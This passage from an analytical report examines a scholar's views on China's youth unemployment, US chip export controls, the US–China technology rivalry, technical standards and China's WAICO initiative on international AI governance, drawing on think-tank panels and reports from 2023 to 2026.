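The timing supports her, because youth unemployment had already reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, when generative AI had barely reached the Chinese public. The government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Lubin recalled a journalist showing him data that put the average starting salary for graduates of Tsinghua, one of China's best universities, at perhaps $35,000 in 2019 and about $20,000 in 2023, though he warned that he did not remember the exact numbers. AI did not cause this slump, but it may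 be making it worse.

Yu expects changes to school and university curricula to help. She said that the skilled factory jobs now going unfilled require training in large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but she gave no figures, and it seems unlikely that most of these vacancies require that skill. Kynge described a Xiaomi car factory in Beijing with no people on the production line. If many factories automate in this way, the AI+ initiative could remove some of the jobs for which young people are supposed to retrain.

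Bland also asked whether people were ready to "eat bitterness", a Chinese expression for enduring hardship, for the sake of Xi's goals. Yu thought this came naturally to senior officials who lived through the upheavals of the Mao years. People born since the 1980s have known only a booming economy, and the party will have to explain to them why opportunities are fewer. She thought the war in the Middle East had made the party's case easier for now, because petrol prices had risen by only about 10 per cent in China, against 25 per cent worldwide. Lubin was gloomier and spoke of a sense of despair among households.

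Before October 2027, provincial leaders have little reason to slow the spread of AI for young people's sake. Yu said growth and investment in technology could earn them promotion, but she did not mention jobs for graduates.

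## How does she see the rivalry with the United States and China's part in international AI rules?

In her 2023 paper Yu called a race for global technological supremacy the "underlying driver" of the rivalry between China and the United States, with each country looking for weak points in the other's supply chains. She has since argued that American export controls pushed China to develop its own chips faster. She has said very little about international rules for AI, but her writing on technical standards and her remarks on how Beijing uses the United Nations help explain what China is doing with WAICO.

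### A race for technological supremacy

*US–China Strategic Competition* (Schneider-Petsinger, Wang and colleagues, 2019) expressed the idea in almost the same words before her paper did, when the two governments were still arguing mainly about tariffs. Yu wrote the 2019 paper's chapter on technical standards, her earliest known work on technology.

Her point about supply chains has held up well. In October 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It later suspended most of them under the Busan truce, but its April 2025 controls on magnets and heavy rare earths stayed in place, according to Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026). When Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, a continued supply of rare earths was one of the few concrete things the US government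 wanted.

It is harder to show that technology drives the rivalry. Before the same summit, Xi signalled that Taiwan was at the top of his agenda. On the early 2026 panel about world order, the political scientist Joseph Torigian said Xi believes the West will not coexist with a different political system and so wants to constrain China. If that is right, the rivalry would continue even if neither country had a technological lead to defend. Yu wrote that the tensions go "well beyond ideology", but she was writing about science policy, where technology was likely to look central.

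The word "race" also implies that both countries want the same thing. Kynge argued in August 2026 that they are "running very different races" in AI. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed and are pursuing artificial general intelligence, while Chinese companies release cheap models that anyone can download and modify. Yu has not said what supremacy would consist of or how anyone would know that one side had it.

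Kynge told the early 2026 panel that China had already won the technology race, though he thought the two countries were roughly level in AI. Yu did not declare a winner. According to Chatham House's transcript, she said that Beijing was worried about its own supply chains and that the Politburo, meeting at the end of 2025, had warned of fiercer trade conflicts.

### Did export controls speed up China's chip industry?

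At the April 2026 panel on China's economic model, an online viewer asked whether American export controls had failed. Kynge said they had "completely failed". Yu then called them an "accelerator" for China's development of its own semiconductors, according to Chatham House's transcript. Kynge agreed, but Yu did not say whether she thought the controls had completely failed. Her claim differs from his, because controls could hold China back for several years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry.

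Yu had been saying something similar for years. In her 2019 chapter, three years before Washington introduced its broad controls on advanced chips, she wrote that American attempts to block Chinese technology had "inadvertently emboldened" Beijing to seek self-sufficiency. In 2023 she wrote that pressure from the United States and its allies had accelerated ambitions Xi already held. Her 2026 remark is about what Chinese industry has achieved rather than what Beijing wanted, and it needs more evidence than she gave.

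Some evidence supports her. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says China responded to the controls with an "all-out effort" to innovate in chips and end its dependence on foreign sources. Washington later relaxed the controls and approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, but Chatham House found in May 2026 that China was still pushing increasingly towards domestic technology. This suggests that the controls changed Beijing's view of American suppliers in a way that a new licence could not reverse.

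Yu said in 2023 that Chinese companies preferred foreign suppliers, and that preference suggests how the controls might have helped. Once Washington could cut off those suppliers, Chinese chipmakers had a chance to win customers who would previously have ignored them. Yu did not make this connection in April, but it is probably the best argument for her claim.

The effect of the controls is hard to judge, mainly because China was already trying to become more self-reliant in technology. Made in China 2025 came before the controls, and Yu wrote in 2023 that a decade of vast spending on semiconductors had not closed the gap with the United States. Kynge thinks Beijing has been planning for at least 25 years to reduce its dependence on the West. The controls probably made the existing programme more urgent and brought it more customers, but nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without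 them.

Chinese chips are also still behind. Kynge's best example of progress was Huawei, which links thousands of its Ascend 910C chips into "superclusters". He said the latest had 15,000 chips and could outperform a comparable Nvidia system. But he added that far fewer of Nvidia's newest chips can deliver the same computing power, so Huawei is making up for weaker chips by using more of them. China still lacks the advanced lithography machines needed to make the best chips. *China Trends 24*, from the French think tank Institut Montaigne, expected the 15th Five-Year Plan to set targets for "breakthroughs" in the most advanced generations of chips, which implies that China had yet to master them.

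Kynge told the same audience that China might be running short of computing power. One Chinese AI company had raised its prices by 50 per cent, and he thought a shortage could slow the spread of AI. Demand was growing very quickly, so the controls may not be the main cause. But the controls are meant to restrict China's computing power, so a shortage makes "completely failed" look too strong.

Two of his other examples weaken Yu's case. He said that traders in Tianjin openly sell banned Nvidia chips and that Chinese companies use data centres abroad, including in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Both practices help Chinese AI companies, but a company that can still get Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's, so the controls should help China's chip industry most where they are hardest to evade.

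Good Chinese models do not settle the matter either. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat leading American models in tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, Aqib Zakaria said it had shattered the illusion that the United States was pulling further ahead. American companies have since released stronger models. Kimi K3 shows that the controls did not keep China out of the top tier, but it is impossible to tell from a model's test scores whose chips its developer used.

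Analysts also disagree about how much chips matter. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that computing power should be the main measure of the competition and criticizes the way people alternately hail and vilify export controls. A Chatham House comment (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that AI has outgrown a policy focused on hardware and that controls alone "will largely fail" to slow China. Yu could be right about the chip industry whichever view of AI is correct.

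She added that China has the roads, water supply and cheap electricity that chip production requires. This matters because controls can spur a domestic industry only in a country able to build one. Cheap electricity may also make Huawei's approach more affordable, since a large cluster of weaker chips probably uses more power than a small cluster of better ones. However, Yu was talking about manufacturing and testing chips and did not mention data centres.

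By late 2026 Washington had moved to allow H200 chip sales to China but was still working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced lithography equipment out of the country. Trump and Xi met again at the White House on 24 September but left their technology competition unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether the detailed chip rules have changed since then.

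### What China still needs from abroad

Yu is more cautious than Kynge about how secure all this has made China. In April 2026 she said that a country aiming to be the world's centre of high-end manufacturing needs a resilient global supply chain, including the raw materials for semiconductors, and that 90 per cent of China's imports and exports travel by sea. China seemed to be coping well with the war in the Middle East, but she thought its reliance on these connections was a medium-term weakness.

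She listed rare earths among the materials China needs from a well-connected world, a poor example because China dominates their supply. Her wider argument that China needs such a world is sound, because self-reliance cannot replace foreign customers. Even if China made all its own chips, it would still need open shipping routes to sell its cars and machines.

Lubin, a fellow panellist, agreed with her about the weakness but thought Beijing had been very successful at what he calls "asymmetric decoupling", which means depending less on other countries while making them depend more on China. Kynge, also on the panel, worried that this success could become dangerous. China had a trade surplus of $1.2 trillion in 2025, and he doubted that Europe and others would tolerate it for long.

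Months earlier, Kynge had said that China had escaped almost all the economic "chokeholds" the West once had on it, with imported energy and iron ore as partial exceptions. He did not mention lithography machines, a serious omission because they come from a few suppliers in countries that work with Washington.

Yu's concern about trade probably also explains the sharpest disagreement of the early 2026 panel. Bland asked each speaker whether the breakdown of the global order was more of an opportunity or a threat from China's perspective. Yu said it was a threat, while Torigian and Kynge said it was an opportunity, as did Bland when the audience asked him. Speakers could give only one-word answers, so Yu could not explain hers, but it fits her view that China's economy needs stable neighbours, reliable supplies and open seas.

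### Technical standards and UN votes

Yu's 2019 chapter, which is mainly about 5G and never discusses AI, is the closest she has come to writing about international rules for AI. She argued that technical standards decide who sets the rules and who has to follow them, even though they look like a neutral matter for engineers. The followers bear heavy costs when they switch to someone else's standard.

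She described two ways of setting a standard. A dominant company can spread its own, as Microsoft did with Windows, or companies and governments can seek approval from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Yu thought China had become good at the second method. It had mostly followed the existing rules, gained influence inside the institutions and won international approval for a Chinese standard for connected devices. She thought Beijing wanted to change the system without overturning it.

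She thought politics would hold China back. Foreign governments feared that Beijing could use companies such as Huawei for spying, and Beijing's heavy-handed interventions added to that fear. China had the money and ambition to lead, she concluded, but lacked "sufficient political credibility to win over competing nations".

By early 2026 she was paying more attention to developing countries. She said Beijing wants a UN "stamp" on each of its global initiatives because the UN gives every country, however small, one vote. China also channels the modest funding for these initiatives through existing institutions.

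Kynge thought the Belt and Road Initiative was still the main attraction of Chinese-led groups, because governments join them hoping for the next loan. Yu disagreed, saying the programme had become less important to Beijing, which needs the money at home, and that countries used to treating China as a lender of last resort could be disappointed. Kynge cited $2.2 trillion in Chinese development lending between 2000 and 2024, but a cumulative total cannot show whether Beijing's priorities have changed recently.

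She was also pessimistic about Europe. China now competes directly with European companies in advanced products, and she thought the resulting job losses could strengthen the far right. She added that European governments expect diplomacy to reflect shared values, while China and many developing countries are used to a more transactional approach. These tensions would presumably make it harder for China to win European support for its ideas on AI, though Yu did not say so.

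### China's offer on AI

China's campaign to shape AI rules began in earnest in October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. The initiative called for cooperation and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) points out that Xi announced it a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. China's proposals on governance were therefore also a protest against export controls from the start.

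China had accepted an invitation to the AI safety summit held a few weeks later at Bletchley Park in Britain, but kept open the option of withdrawing. It attended and joined other countries in pledging to address AI's risks together, according to King's College London's *World must pay attention to China's science leadership, warns expert*. Beijing has therefore been willing to work within a Western-led process while promoting its own, much as Yu said it did with technical standards.

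In 2025 China proposed WAICO and published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promised to help developing countries gain real access to AI. Xi launched the organisation in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He also called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems to keep AI secure.

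Kynge reports that all 29 founding members come from the Global South, in which he includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. A Chinese official told him privately that Beijing plans to add many more. China has also outlined about 5,000 training opportunities, which it would provide through groups such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS.

Searches found no comment by Yu on WAICO, so applying her work to it is an inference. The organisation seems to fit her account of how Beijing leads with ideas and spends cautiously. Training places cost far less than railways, and Chinese companies have already paid to develop the models that other countries can download. Members could also support China in UN votes on AI. But China created WAICO as a new organisation, whereas Yu stressed Beijing's use of existing ones.

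Her 2019 judgement about credibility also looks partly right. No Western government is among the founders, so China has not won over the countries it competes with most directly. But it has attracted 29 other governments, and Yu may have underestimated how much support it could win by offering useful technology to countries that have little of their own.

The disappointment she predicted could arise because five thousand training places are too few for so many countries, or because Beijing may restrict access to Chinese models. Kynge cites a *Financial Times* report that officials have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models. If Beijing stopped the downloads, WAICO's members would lose much of what makes the Chinese offer attractive, and Beijing would be under pressure to provide money instead.

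Kynge is also sceptical about China's idea of keeping AI under human control, which he writes means in practice control by party bodies such as the internet regulator. Yu made a related point in 2023, writing that technology carries the values of those who govern it and that Xi wanted to promote China's domestic norms abroad. Some governments may find party-style control appealing, while others may want only the cheap models, and membership of WAICO does not show which of these a government wants.

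### Talks with Washington

China has also been negotiating directly with the United States. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, officials on both sides were seeking a channel to discuss AI. The two governments adopted a new phrase for their relationship, "constructive strategic stability", according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

A hopeful Chinese account, Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), called AI a major focus of the meeting and discussed whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* was less hopeful, noting that neither government's summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

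These accounts are compatible because the two governments can discuss the dangers of AI without discussing who may buy which chips. They launched a formal dialogue on AI at the White House in September, and ChinaFile lists technology among the difficult questions they left open. In November Xi met Trump again, this time together with Vladimir Putin. In *Yalta this is not*, Maddox (2026) called the meeting "China's show and America's loss".

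Searches found no comments by Yu on any of these meetings. If she is right that a race for technological supremacy drives the rivalry, a dialogue on AI might reduce the risk of accidents but would not end the rivalry. Her view of export controls suggests that Washington now has less to bargain with. Beijing has already decided that it cannot rely on American chips, so an offer to sell more may not persuade it to concede much.
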